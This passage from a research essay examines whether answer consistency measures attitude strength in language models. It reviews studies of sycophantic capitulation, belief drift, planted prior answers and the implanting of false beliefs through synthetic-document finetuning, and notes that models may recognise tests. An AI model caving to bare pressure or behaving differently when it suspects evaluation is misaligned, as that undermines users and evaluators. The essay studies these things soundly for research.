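These results can both be true, because one compares answers within a model and the other compares two ways of questioning it. Among answers with ratings, the confident ones may last longer even if asking for ratings weakens all of them. But the evaluator can't assume that asking for a rating leaves the model's resistance unchanged. If she asks a model how sure it is about euthanasia and then argues with it, it may give way more easily than it would with users who hadn't asked. A consistency score avoids this problem because she can compute it from separate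 conversations.

### Can perfectly consistent answers collapse?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether consistent answers resist pressure. They found 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 runs, then added interfering text to the prompt. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. In their example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as a former vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, until several other agents in the conversation named another mathematician.

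A perfect score over 30 runs therefore does not guarantee resistance. Consistency could still help predict resistance, because all 995 answers were perfectly consistent and less consistent ones might have fallen even further. Thirty runs are also a fairly coarse test of consistency. A model that gives the right answer with a probability of 0.95 will do so in all 30 runs about one time in five, so the 995 questions could include some where the odds of a right answer were 19 to 1 and others where they were many thousands to 1.

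The size of the fall also varied with the interference. In the main experiment, with one piece of interfering text, the same model still answered most questions correctly. Xu and colleagues used this experiment to test a broader measure called Neighbor-Consistency Belief, which combines a model's accuracy on the original question with its accuracy on related ones. For the question about Viana, related questions might ask about the rest of his career. If *p* is the share of correct answers to the original question and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for *m* related questions, then

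score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*).

For example, if a model always answers the original question correctly and answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, it scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Each original question had about eight related ones.

Xu and colleagues took the questions that each model had answered with perfect consistency and compared the highest-scoring 35% to the lowest-scoring 35%. Before the model saw other agents' misleading answers or remarks, accuracy was at least 99% in every group. The table shows accuracy afterward.

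| Model | Lowest scores on related questions | Highest scores on related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning version) | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

The difference is about 10 points for every model. This is some of the better evidence for consistency measures, since it concerns resistance and separates answers that score the same on repeat agreement. It also fits the idea from psychology that attitudes are stronger when people connect them to other things they know and value.

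Applying the measure to euthanasia would be harder. Xu and colleagues scored the related questions against an answer key, whereas the evaluator would have to decide in advance which answers fit together. She would also have to decide what counts as giving way to pressure. Agreement among several agents is some evidence about the name of an obscure official, so a person might sensibly defer to them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether euthanasia is right.

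### Change without an argument

A model's answers can also change when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task that filled the conversation with text. In some tasks, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. In others, a model read political writing or did its own research before answering questions on issues such as gun control and abortion.

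They also observed behaviour by having the model choose between actions that implied different positions. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed and the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Stated position after debate | Action after debate | Stated position after reading | Action after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
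| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tasks, changed 27.2% of its stated positions after reading. Some answers would vary between runs anyway, so to interpret the smaller figures, an evaluator would want to know how many answers change after the model reads an irrelevant text of the same length. The debate figures are probably too large to be explained by this variation, although the two models had disagreed from the start on many of the safety questions.

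After a debate, Claude's stated positions changed fairly little, but 40% of its actions changed. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion, stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An evaluator who argues with a model about euthanasia should therefore repeat her question afterwards and also ask the model to write the hospital's guidance. The model might still say yes but write more restrictive guidance than it would have before the argument.

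For a language model, further training is perhaps the closest equivalent to the months of experience that can change a person's attitude. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on reactions implying low competence with models fine-tuned on reactions implying high competence. In later tests, models in the first group were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that they were wrong. A model that resists every argument in a conversation could therefore change after a modest amount of training. The reverse may also hold, because Xu and colleagues cite studies in which facts learned through later training were easier to dislodge than facts learned in pretraining.

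### A model's own earlier answers

If the evaluator asks all fifty wordings in one conversation, each answer may prime the next.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) showed how strong this effect can be by inventing the earlier answer. Wang and Koch gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point scale and found the position that each model considered most probable. They then presented each dilemma again with a different position, described either as the model's own previous answer or as a view that some people find reasonable. The table shows how often models came to prefer the planted position to their original one.

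| Model | "Your previous answer" | "Some people think" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 36% |

Most of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted 81% of the positions when told to note its previous answer, but only 13% when the prompt left out "your". Newer models adopted far fewer of the positions described as their own (12% for GPT-5.4 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

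Wang and Koch then argued for each model's original position. In cases where the model had adopted a planted position, GPT-4o kept it 26% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 47% and Qwen 2.5 86%. The prompt repeated the planted position alongside the counter-argument, which probably helped to sustain it. An answer may therefore survive one counter-argument because of what the conversation already contains.

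Earlier answers do not always pull later ones in the same direction. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open models on pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He inserted a yes or a no as the model's answer to the first question and measured the effect on the second:

coupling = log-odds of yes after an earlier yes − log-odds of yes after an earlier no.

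A positive coupling means that an earlier yes makes another yes more likely. In 15 of the 19 post-trained models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. Some negative couplings make sense, because someone who calls chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But in one Qwen3 model, the share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong changed only the system prompt, from describing a survey respondent to describing a helpful assistant. The questions were the same, so their meaning can't explain the difference.

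Armstrong inserted the first answers, and models might respond differently to answers they had produced themselves. His questions were also much simpler than the one about euthanasia. Still, the results suggest that a conversation can make a model look more or less consistent than it would if each question came separately.

### Writing an essay

People often move towards a position after writing in favour of it, especially if they believe they chose to write. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for this effect in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about a statistical topic. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia.

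Essays in favour of Putin raised the ratings by 2.2 standard deviations compared with the control essays, and essays against him lowered them by 1.8. Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as very large by human standards, but the comparison is misleading because the standard deviation here measures how much GPT-4o's ratings vary between runs, which is usually much less than people's ratings vary from person to person. The same change therefore looks larger in a more consistent model. If GPT-4o's ratings had been twice as spread out, the same increase from the favourable essays would have been about 1.1 standard deviations.

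The simplest explanation is that a text praising Putin makes further praise more probable, whoever wrote it. To test this, Lehr and colleagues ran 900 more conversations and told GPT-4o in half of them that it could choose which essay to write. Its ratings moved further in both directions when it had a choice. After favourable essays, the average rating was 1.24 with a choice and 0.85 without, in standard deviations of all the ratings. Differences in essay quality did not explain the effect of choice.

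Lehr and colleagues take the effect of choice as a sign of something like a self. But the offer of a choice is also text in the conversation, and GPT-4o may have followed a pattern in its training data, where people who freely choose to praise someone probably like him more than people who are told to. Either way, GPT-4o's rating of a very familiar politician changed after a task that gave it no new information about him.

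### Resistance can be a trained reflex

So far, this section has used resistance to judge consistency, but developers can also train models to resist. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each of their six models on 400 examples in which persuasion had worked, teaching it to recognise the tactics and keep the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini's robustness rose from 60.1% to 98.6% and Mistral's from 35.7% to 79.3%, while Llama 3.3's barely changed. (GPT-4o-mini's 60.1% is an average over subjects and persuasion strategies, so it is lower than the 84.0% for general facts.)

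All of the persuasion in this study favoured wrong answers, so a model that ignored everything a user said would have scored 100%. GPT-4o-mini also reached 95.0% without any training when the system prompt told it to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. That one instruction can hardly have given it a separate strong attitude on each of hundreds of questions. It more likely changed how the model handles arguments in general, much as a rule about neutrality can produce the same refusal on many issues.

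Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured possible downsides of such training in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They tested four small open models in two situations. In one, the model had answered correctly and a user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason. In the other, the model had answered incorrectly and received a note with relevant evidence.

| Model | Right answers abandoned under bare pressure | Wrong answers corrected after evidence |
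|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

Qwen3 resisted pressure much more than the other models but was almost as willing to accept evidence, so a model can resist pressure without ignoring the user. The researchers then trained each model to keep its correct answers under pressure. This worked on all four sets of questions for every model except Qwen3, which gave in more often afterwards. But in 9 of the 12 successful cases, the model also became less responsive to evidence in at least one of the two ways the researchers presented it.

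Some of these losses were small and others severe. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave in to bare pressure 33 points less often after the training, but corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. On questions about obscure people and works, the same model improved at both. Training for both goals at once reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. Ma and colleagues also found that the parts of the models responsible for the two behaviours overlapped substantially, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

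Xu and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer to a question whatever text came before it. This raised its accuracy under interference to 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative, but they warn that the same method could protect false information from correction. If developers train for consistency and resistance together, the two scores may rise together across models without either reflecting the strength of a particular attitude.

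### Weak arguments and strong ones

A person with a firm view on euthanasia should become at least a little less sure of it after reading good evidence that legalisation has harmed patients. Bare insistence should have much less effect. An evaluator can look for the same difference in a model by giving it a weak argument and a strong one for the same conclusion, in separate conversations. Suppose three models answer yes under all fifty wordings, and she measures the probability of yes:

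| Model | Before | After a weak argument | After a strong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Model C has a weak attitude by this test, no matter how consistent its answers were. Model A responds like a person who has a strong view but listens to arguments. Model B may have an even stronger view, or a trained habit of ignoring arguments. If the evaluator records only whether the answer changes, A and B will look the same, because both still answer yes.

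Models seem able to make this distinction in some settings. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that every model it tested became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting evidence and less confident after contrary evidence. Most gave little weight to inconclusive results. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that, on controversial questions, the content of the arguments consistently explained how they steered the answers.

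The results are less encouraging when models judge political arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that earlier researchers had classified as strong or weak. Only two models rated the arguments' strength roughly as expected on oil drilling, and only one did on the DREAM Act, a proposed US immigration law. If a model can't tell strong arguments from weak ones, equal reactions to both are little evidence about its attitude.

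It is also unclear who should decide which arguments are strong. Human readers could rate them, but *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models judging whether a reply would change someone's view relied on different cues than people did. The models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic over ones that offered something new. Models may agree more with one another, since *MillStone* (2025) found that an argument that persuades one model is likely to persuade others. The evaluator could use arguments that both human readers and a separate group of models rate as strong.

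The two arguments also need to be for positions equally far from the model's original one. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, models readily moved to a position two points away on the seven-point scale but hardly ever to one four or more points away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never made the larger move in 157 trials. Even when models did not move that far, they became less confident of their original positions. An argument for banning euthanasia completely might therefore leave a supporter's answer unchanged, while an argument for stricter safeguards changes it. That difference could come from the distance between the positions rather than the quality of the reasons. On a small set of factual questions, most models showed no clear effect of distance, so the factual studies of resistance may not apply to moral issues.

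Finally, she needs a control conversation that asks for the answer again without any argument. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that kept its verdict of "acceptable" when the user only asked for a final answer, but switched to "wrong" when the user added one line claiming to be fairly confident that it was wrong. The control should also include rewording, because when Wang and Koch reworded some of the dilemmas twice, a model's most probable position stayed the same across all three versions in only 50% to 75% of cases.

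If a model behaves like B, the evaluator can test it on a question where the right response is known. She might tell it that euthanasia is illegal in a country where the law has recently changed, then show it the text of the new law. If the model accepts the correction but keeps its answer to the moral question, it may well have a strong attitude. If it rejects the correction too, it probably kept its moral answer because it tends not to change any answer.

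## What evidence would validate a measure of attitude strength for models?

Researchers have mostly studied models' consistency, behaviour and resistance to argument in separate experiments. To find out whether a consistency score measures attitude strength, an evaluator would have to observe all three for the same attitudes. She could then check whether a model is more likely to act on the answers it gives consistently, and less likely to abandon them when someone argues against them.

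Researchers can't compare a consistency score with attitude strength itself, because nobody can observe strength directly. Psychologists have the same problem with most of what they measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers infer from many observations, none of which defines it alone. A construct gets its meaning from a network of predictions about what people who have it will do. For attitude strength, the predictions are that a strong attitude will last, resist argument, and influence thinking and behaviour. A measure of strength gains support when these predictions come true more often for attitudes with high scores.

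On this view, consistency is not automatically evidence of validity. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency may lower a test's validity, and that whether stable scores support validity depends on the theory of the construct. A test of someone's current mood, for instance, should give different results on different days. According to the theory of attitude strength, strong attitudes should produce answers that stay the same over time and under pressure. It is much less clear that the answers should also stay the same across wordings, given what Krosnick and Schuman found in people.

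### Four kinds of evidence

The evaluator needs four kinds of evidence:

- convergent evidence, that different measures of strength agree with one another;
- discriminant evidence, that the score does not agree too closely with measures of something else;
- predictive evidence, that the score forecasts outcomes she observes afterwards;
- incremental evidence, that it forecasts them better than simpler measures do.

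Agreement between two measures is better evidence of validity when the measures are more different. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between two very similar methods of measuring the same thing and validity as agreement between two very different ones. Agreement among a model's answers to fifty wordings of one multiple-choice question is near the reliability end. Agreement between those answers and the guidance the model drafts for a hospital is much nearer the validity end.

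Scores from similar methods can correlate even when they don't measure the same trait. Campbell and Fiske reanalyse a 1934 study in which pupils rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The pupils' ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. The ratings probably reflected a general opinion of each classmate more than four separate traits, although the word-association test was unreliable.

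A measure can also fail by correlating too strongly with a measure of something else. In another of their examples, three parts of a 1930s test of "social intelligence" correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The results therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Cronbach and Meehl suggest squaring the correlation between a test and something irrelevant to the construct to find the minimum share of the test's reliable variation that is irrelevant. An evaluator could apply this check to a consistency metric by correlating models' consistency on attitude questions with their consistency on trivial choices, such as blue or green. If the correlation were 0.6, at least 36% of the reliable variation in the metric's scores would have nothing to do with attitudes.

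### One model on one issue

The best unit of analysis for the study is one model on one issue, such as a particular model on euthanasia. If the evaluator gave each model a single score for all issues, she would be comparing models that also differ in size, post-training and much else. She would also have few cases, as Contreras did with 25 models. If she compares issues within a single model, the temperature and training stay the same, and she can write hundreds of issues.

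A researcher should analyse each model separately and see whether the results agree. A model's answers on related issues, such as euthanasia and refusing treatment, are not independent evidence, so two hundred issues drawn from a hundred topics provide more evidence than two hundred drawn from ten.

For each issue, she collects the following before she looks at any behaviour:

| Measure | How she obtains it |
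|---|---|
| Attitude | Average position across wordings, from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour) |
| Consistency | How little the position varies across wordings |
| Extremity | Distance of the average position from zero |
| Stock-answer rate | Share of replies that decline to take a position |
| Trivial-choice consistency | The consistency score for an arbitrary choice in the same format |
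| Familiarity | How much published text discusses the issue |

Stock answers count only towards the fourth measure, so the researcher has to leave out issues on which the model hardly ever takes a position. She also gives each issue its own matching trivial question, because a single trivial-choice consistency score for the whole model could not explain differences between issues.

The seven-point scale matters because, with yes/no answers to one prompt, repeat agreement and extremity are the same quantity.

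The number of wordings matters too, because an attitude measured with error predicts everything less well. Suppose a model's positions have a variance of 1 across issues, and on half of the issues its single answers also vary around its position with a variance of 1. If an evaluator uses one answer per issue, the link between attitude and behaviour will look half as strong on those issues, even if the model acts on all its attitudes equally. She would wrongly conclude that the more consistent attitudes are stronger, when she has only measured them more accurately. If she averaged fifty answers with independent errors, the link would shrink by only about 2%.

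### Observing the behaviour

The evaluator has to observe the behaviour in separate conversations, so that the model's earlier answers can't prime it. For each issue, she sets several tasks that the attitude could influence but that don't ask about it. On euthanasia, the model might draft the hospital's guidance, compile a reading list and advise a family. Readers who have not seen the model's answers then rate how far each result favours legal euthanasia, again from −3 to +3, and the evaluator averages their ratings.

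Several tasks are better than one because any single task may give the model little opportunity to express the view. They also let the researcher check whether the behaviour ratings are reliable. If the ratings of the reading list are unrelated to the ratings of the guidance, no measure of attitude strength could predict both.

### The moderation test

To test whether attitudes predict behaviour better where the answers are more consistent, the evaluator fits the following equation to her issues:

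behaviour = *b*₀ + *b*₁·attitude + *b*₂·consistency + *b*₃·(attitude × consistency) + controls + (controls × attitude)

Here *b*₁ is the link between attitude and behaviour on an issue of average consistency, and *b*₃ is how much that link grows as consistency rises. *b*₂ shows only whether the model's work is more favourable on the issues where it answers consistently, which is irrelevant to strength. The controls are the other four measures in the table.

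Suppose she converts every measure to standard units, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, leaves out the controls at first, and finds that *b*₁ is 0.30 and *b*₃ is 0.20. The slope, the predicted change in behaviour for one unit of attitude, is *b*₁ + *b*₃ × consistency. It is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 on issues one standard deviation above average in consistency, and 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 on issues one standard deviation below. An evaluator who knew the model's answers could predict its drafts fairly well on the more consistent issues and hardly at all on the less consistent ones.

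She then adds the controls, and *b*₃ falls to 0.02, with slopes of 0.32 and 0.28. Consistency would have predictive value on its own but almost no incremental value over the controls. If two issues were alike on the controls, knowing which had the more consistent answers would hardly help her decide which answer to rely on.

Conner, Wilding and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence*, ran this kind of test on people. They tested whether the gap between what people think of something and how they feel about it changes how well their attitude predicts their behavior. They asked 136 adults about eating a low-fat diet and, a month later, about what they had eaten. When thoughts and feelings matched closely, each extra point on the attitude scale went with 2.9 more points of low-fat eating, compared with 1.5 for an average gap and 0.04 for a large one. The pattern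 held when they controlled for ambivalence and its interaction with attitude, which is the kind of check that consistency scores need.

### Why the controls need interactions

It is tempting to add the controls alone, without multiplying them by attitude. Yzerbyt, Muller and Judd (2004), in *Adjusting researchers' approach to adjustment*, show that this does nothing to remove the bias. In standard units, their result is

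estimated *b*₃ = true *b*₃ + (the control's interaction with attitude) × *r*,

where *r* is the correlation between the control and consistency. They derived it for experiments in which researchers assign one of the variables at random, so here it holds only if a model's attitudes are unrelated to both consistency and the control.

In the example, familiarity could account for the whole difference. Suppose the model answers more consistently on familiar issues (*r* = 0.60) and also acts on its attitudes more on those issues (an interaction of 0.30 between familiarity and attitude), and the true *b*₃ is 0.02. If the evaluator leaves out that interaction, she will estimate *b*₃ as 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.20, even if she includes familiarity itself in the equation.

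A simulation by Yzerbyt and colleagues shows how often this would mislead her. They set the true interaction to zero, the control's interaction to 0.6 and the correlation to 0.8, then drew samples of 100 cases. The incomplete equation produced a significant result in 51% of samples, when the rate should have been 5%. With the complete equation, the control's own interaction was significant in only 35% of samples. The evaluator should therefore keep a control's interaction in the equation even if it is not significant.

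Psychologists have often missed this problem. Yzerbyt and colleagues found 21 articles in four journals from 2002 where it could arise, and all 21 had left the interaction out. In a study of smoking among 4,933 British teenagers, Conner and colleagues found that a close match between thoughts and feelings strengthened the link between attitude and a breath test a year later. This held when they controlled for past smoking, but they did not let past smoking interact with attitude.

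Effects of this kind sometimes disappear. *Action planning as predictor of health protective and health risk behavior*, a study of diet, found that making plans strengthened the link between people's intentions and what they did (*t* = 2.15). The effect was no longer significant once the researchers added past behaviour to the model (*t* = 0.80).

### Ways to get the wrong answer

*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) describes errors that a larger sample would not fix. One occurs when a scale's range is too narrow. If readers already give the model's drafts on some issues the most favourable rating, a stronger attitude can't raise it, and the link between attitude and behaviour looks weaker on those issues. In Rohrer and Arslan's simulated data, a ceiling alone produces an interaction where none exists. They recommend statistical models that account for the limits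 of the scale.

They also distinguish slopes from correlations. The correlation between attitude and behaviour depends on how spread out the model's positions are, as well as on the slope, so comparing correlations between a consistent half and an inconsistent half of the issues would be simpler but could mislead. Suppose the slope is 0.3 in both halves, so that a one-point difference in attitude has the same effect on behaviour, but the positions have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the consistent issues and 0.5 on the inconsistent ones. If other influences on behaviour have a standard deviation of 1, the correlations will be 0.41 and 0.15, and the consistent answers will seem to guide behaviour more.

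Estimating an interaction also takes a lot of data. With 300 independent issues and the correlation of 0.60 in the example, the margin of error on *b*₃ would be about ±0.13, so an estimate of 0.02 would be compatible with a true value of 0.10 or more. With 1,000 issues, the margin would be about ±0.07.

Because so many choices affect the result, the evaluator should fix the scales, the controls and the predicted signs before she collects the behaviour.

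### A parallel test for resistance

*Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, a review of research on people's intentions, recommends testing possible signs of strength against stability and resistance to change as well as behaviour. For resistance, the evaluator puts each issue through two kinds of new conversation. In one, the model reads a counter-argument and then answers again. In the other, it answers again after a neutral text of the same length. She fits

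movement = *c*₀ + *c*₁·pressure + *c*₂·consistency + *c*₃·(pressure × consistency) + controls + (controls × pressure)

Movement is how far the answer shifts towards the argument's side. Pressure is 1 with the counter-argument and 0 with the neutral text, so *c*₁ is the extra movement that the argument causes on an issue of average consistency. If consistency measures strength, *c*₃ should be negative. For example, if *c*₁ is 1.0 scale points and *c*₃ is −0.4, the argument adds 0.6 points of movement on highly consistent issues and 1.4 points on inconsistent ones.

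She should run this test once with bare insistence and once with good evidence, to tell strong attitudes from plain stubbornness.

The choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose a researcher measures movement in probabilities, and an argument divides the odds of a yes by 10 on every issue. A probability of 0.99 falls to 0.91, while one of 0.60 falls to 0.13. The more consistent answer looks far more resistant in percentage points, even though the odds of both fell by the same factor. Rohrer and Arslan give an invented example in which a company's mentoring scheme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among office staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The office staff benefit more in percentage points, but the remote staff benefit more in relative terms.

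Both scales are valid, but they answer different questions. A hospital that wants to know how often users will talk the model out of its answer needs probabilities, while someone asking whether an argument has less force against a consistent answer needs odds, because probabilities near 1 have to fall slowly at first.

### What each explanation predicts

The two tests, together with the checks from earlier sections, can separate the explanations for a high consistency score.

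| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Consistency measures strength | *b*₃ is positive and *c*₃ negative, and both survive the controls |
| Stock answers | The model is neutral when asked, but its drafts on the same issues take sides |
| Memorised answers | Consistency drops on newly written questions, and consistent answers to published ones don't guide the drafts |
| Sampling settings or general narrowing | Trivial choices are about as consistent as the issues, and *b*₃ and *c*₃ are near zero |
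| Extremity | *b*₃ and *c*₃ shrink towards zero once extremity and its interactions are in the equations |
| Training for consistency | Training raises the score but leaves behaviour and resistance unchanged |
| General stubbornness | The model resists on every issue, whatever its consistency, and also rejects factual corrections |
| Priming | Answers predict behaviour only when both are in the same conversation |

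Different explanations could be true of the same model on different issues. A model might give stock answers on party politics and memorised ones on trolley problems, while its answers on medical ethics guide its work. In that case, a single *b*₃ for all the issues would be a misleading average, so the evaluator should estimate it separately for each kind of issue.

Extremity is the hardest explanation to interpret. In people, more extreme attitudes tend to be stronger, so extremity may be part of why consistency predicts behaviour. If *b*₃ disappears when the equation includes extremity, consistency could still be a sign of strength, but it would add no information beyond the average position, which is easier to compute.

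### Calibration on trained models

An evaluator can train one copy of a model to hold a view shallowly and another to hold it deeply, then check whether their consistency scores differ. Because she creates the difference in strength herself, she knows what caused it, which she can't learn from correlations among a model's existing attitudes. Cronbach and Meehl recommend this kind of test when it is hard to establish otherwise who has more of the quality being measured.

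Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, have done much of this for facts. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They used three methods:

- prompting, where a persuasive system prompt tells the model that the claim is true;
- mechanistic editing, which changes selected numbers inside the model that store a fact;
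- synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on 40,000 generated texts, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world where the claim is true.

They then tested how deeply the model held the belief. They asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether the belief affected other tasks. They tested whether the belief was robust by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model represented the claim as true.

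Prompted models used the false claims in their work but often abandoned them under challenge. Mechanistic editing did badly on most tests. Training on documents often produced beliefs that generalised and withstood challenge, and asking a reasoning model to think for longer made little difference. This training was less effective for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

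The same approach could calibrate a measure of attitude strength. The evaluator takes a model with no clear view on some issue and makes two copies. She trains one on thousands of varied texts by people who hold the view, including memoirs, speeches and letters, and the other on the same amount of text that only rewords a single short statement. Slocum and colleagues found that variety was a key reason their implanted facts spread so widely, so the second copy's view should be shallower. She confirms this with tests of behaviour and resistance, then compares the two copies' consistency scores. If both copies answer yes to all fifty wordings, the score can't detect the difference. If the copy trained on varied texts scores clearly higher on several issues, that would be good evidence for the metric.

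The training texts should not look like the test. If the evaluator trained a copy on survey questions with the answers she wanted, a high score would show only that the training had worked on survey questions. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching, where a test may still measure ability if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as his score, but is a poor measure if only the score rises. The training texts should also leave out hospital guidance, reading lists and anything else that the behaviour tasks ask for. Slocum and colleagues could take the smart-oven result seriously because their documents looked nothing like a programming task.

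She also needs to check that the training has not made the model bring up the view even in unrelated text. A model that mentions assisted dying in a recipe would seem to have a strong attitude on any behaviour test. Slocum and colleagues had this problem until they marked their documents with a tag and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

This calibration is limited because, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, they studied isolated facts, and training may affect values differently. A false baking temperature conflicts with a few known facts, whereas a view on euthanasia has to fit with views on autonomy, medicine and law. A metric that passes when tested on implanted attitudes might also fail on those a model acquired in its original training.

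### Can a model have anything at stake?

A more basic objection comes from economists who ask people to value things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. They can't look up the right answer, so they have worked out ways to judge whether answers are credible. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, apply these to language models and find that most carry over. Three do not:

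- criterion validity, which compares what people say they would pay with what they do pay;
- incentive compatibility, which means that the format of the question rewards an honest answer;
- consequentiality, which means that people believe their answers will affect what happens.

All three depend on a respondent with something at stake. Alexander and Kling say the three have "no direct analogue" in a model, which has nothing to lose.

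The objection matters because a person's behaviour is a good check on her words only when she has to give something up to act. A voter who gives up her evenings to canvass provides stronger evidence that she cares than if she only said so. A model gives up nothing when it drafts guidance in favour of euthanasia, so its draft may be only another statement of its view in a different format.

Alexander and Kling's own experiment shows how uninformative free answers can be. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at various annual taxes. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 runs, even at $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000, so its repeat agreement was perfect. Yet when asked for the highest tax worth paying, it gave median answers of only $575 to $1,650, even though the household in that question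 had a higher income. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did respond to price, recommending a yes vote at $3,000 in 0% and 8% of runs, respectively. Alexander and Kling stress that even these results show only that the models' answers are coherent. A model could produce them with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income.

They suggest that agentic evaluation, in which a model carries out a task by taking actions, could stand in for criterion validity. The evaluator can also build a trade-off into the task. Suppose a model allocates a hospice charity's grants, with instructions to help as many patients as possible but to use its judgement. One grant would also pay for legal advice for patients who request an assisted death, but it would reach fewer patients. The evaluator can vary the difference in patients reached to find the point at which the model stops choosing that grant. She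 can build similar choices for her other issues and use the stopping points as the behaviour in the moderation test.

This measure needs two checks. First, the model should choose the grant less often as it has to give up more patients. A model that always chooses it, as Haiku did with the tax, shows no trade-off. Second, the researcher should offer a grant with a trivial extra feature, such as a blue logo. If the model gives up as many patients for the logo as for the legal advice, its choice is weak evidence of its attitude to assisted dying.

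A trade-off within the task answers part of the objection, because the model has to give up one goal to serve another. But the patients are lost only in the scenario, so the model itself may have nothing at stake. The model may also recognise the scenario as a test. The evaluator can compare its choices when it is told that the charity is real and when it is told that the charity is invented, but the model may not believe her. A model might also refuse to give up any patients because it was trained to put the user's goal first, even though its view would influence its work wherever the instructions left room.

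How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she wants to predict the hospital's guidance, the guidance is the outcome she cares about, and the model does not have to sacrifice anything for it. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about an employer, who needs a test to predict good work and has no interest in the test itself. If the evaluator wants to claim that the model cares about a patient's right to die the way the canvasser cares about her candidate, neither the guidance nor the grants would establish that.

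### Is one score enough?

A consistency score might pass one test and fail the other. The prompted models in the study by Slocum and colleagues acted on their implanted facts but often gave them up when challenged, so in models too, influence on behaviour can occur without resistance. If the same is true of attitudes, users could not tell from a single strength score whether a model's attitude has the property that matters to them. A hospital would care most about influence on drafts, while a company whose chatbot argues with customers would care most about resistance.

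Behaviour may be too broad a category for validating a measure of attitude strength. *On the Relationship between the Indirectly Measured Attitude Towards Beer* tested whether beer drinkers' attitudes predicted their behaviour better when those attitudes came to mind easily. They did predict choices better, but during a taste test, stated attitudes predicted behaviour only among people whose attitudes did not come to mind easily. A standard sign of strength therefore had opposite effects on how well attitudes predicted the two kinds of behaviour, and an average of the two might have shown no effect.

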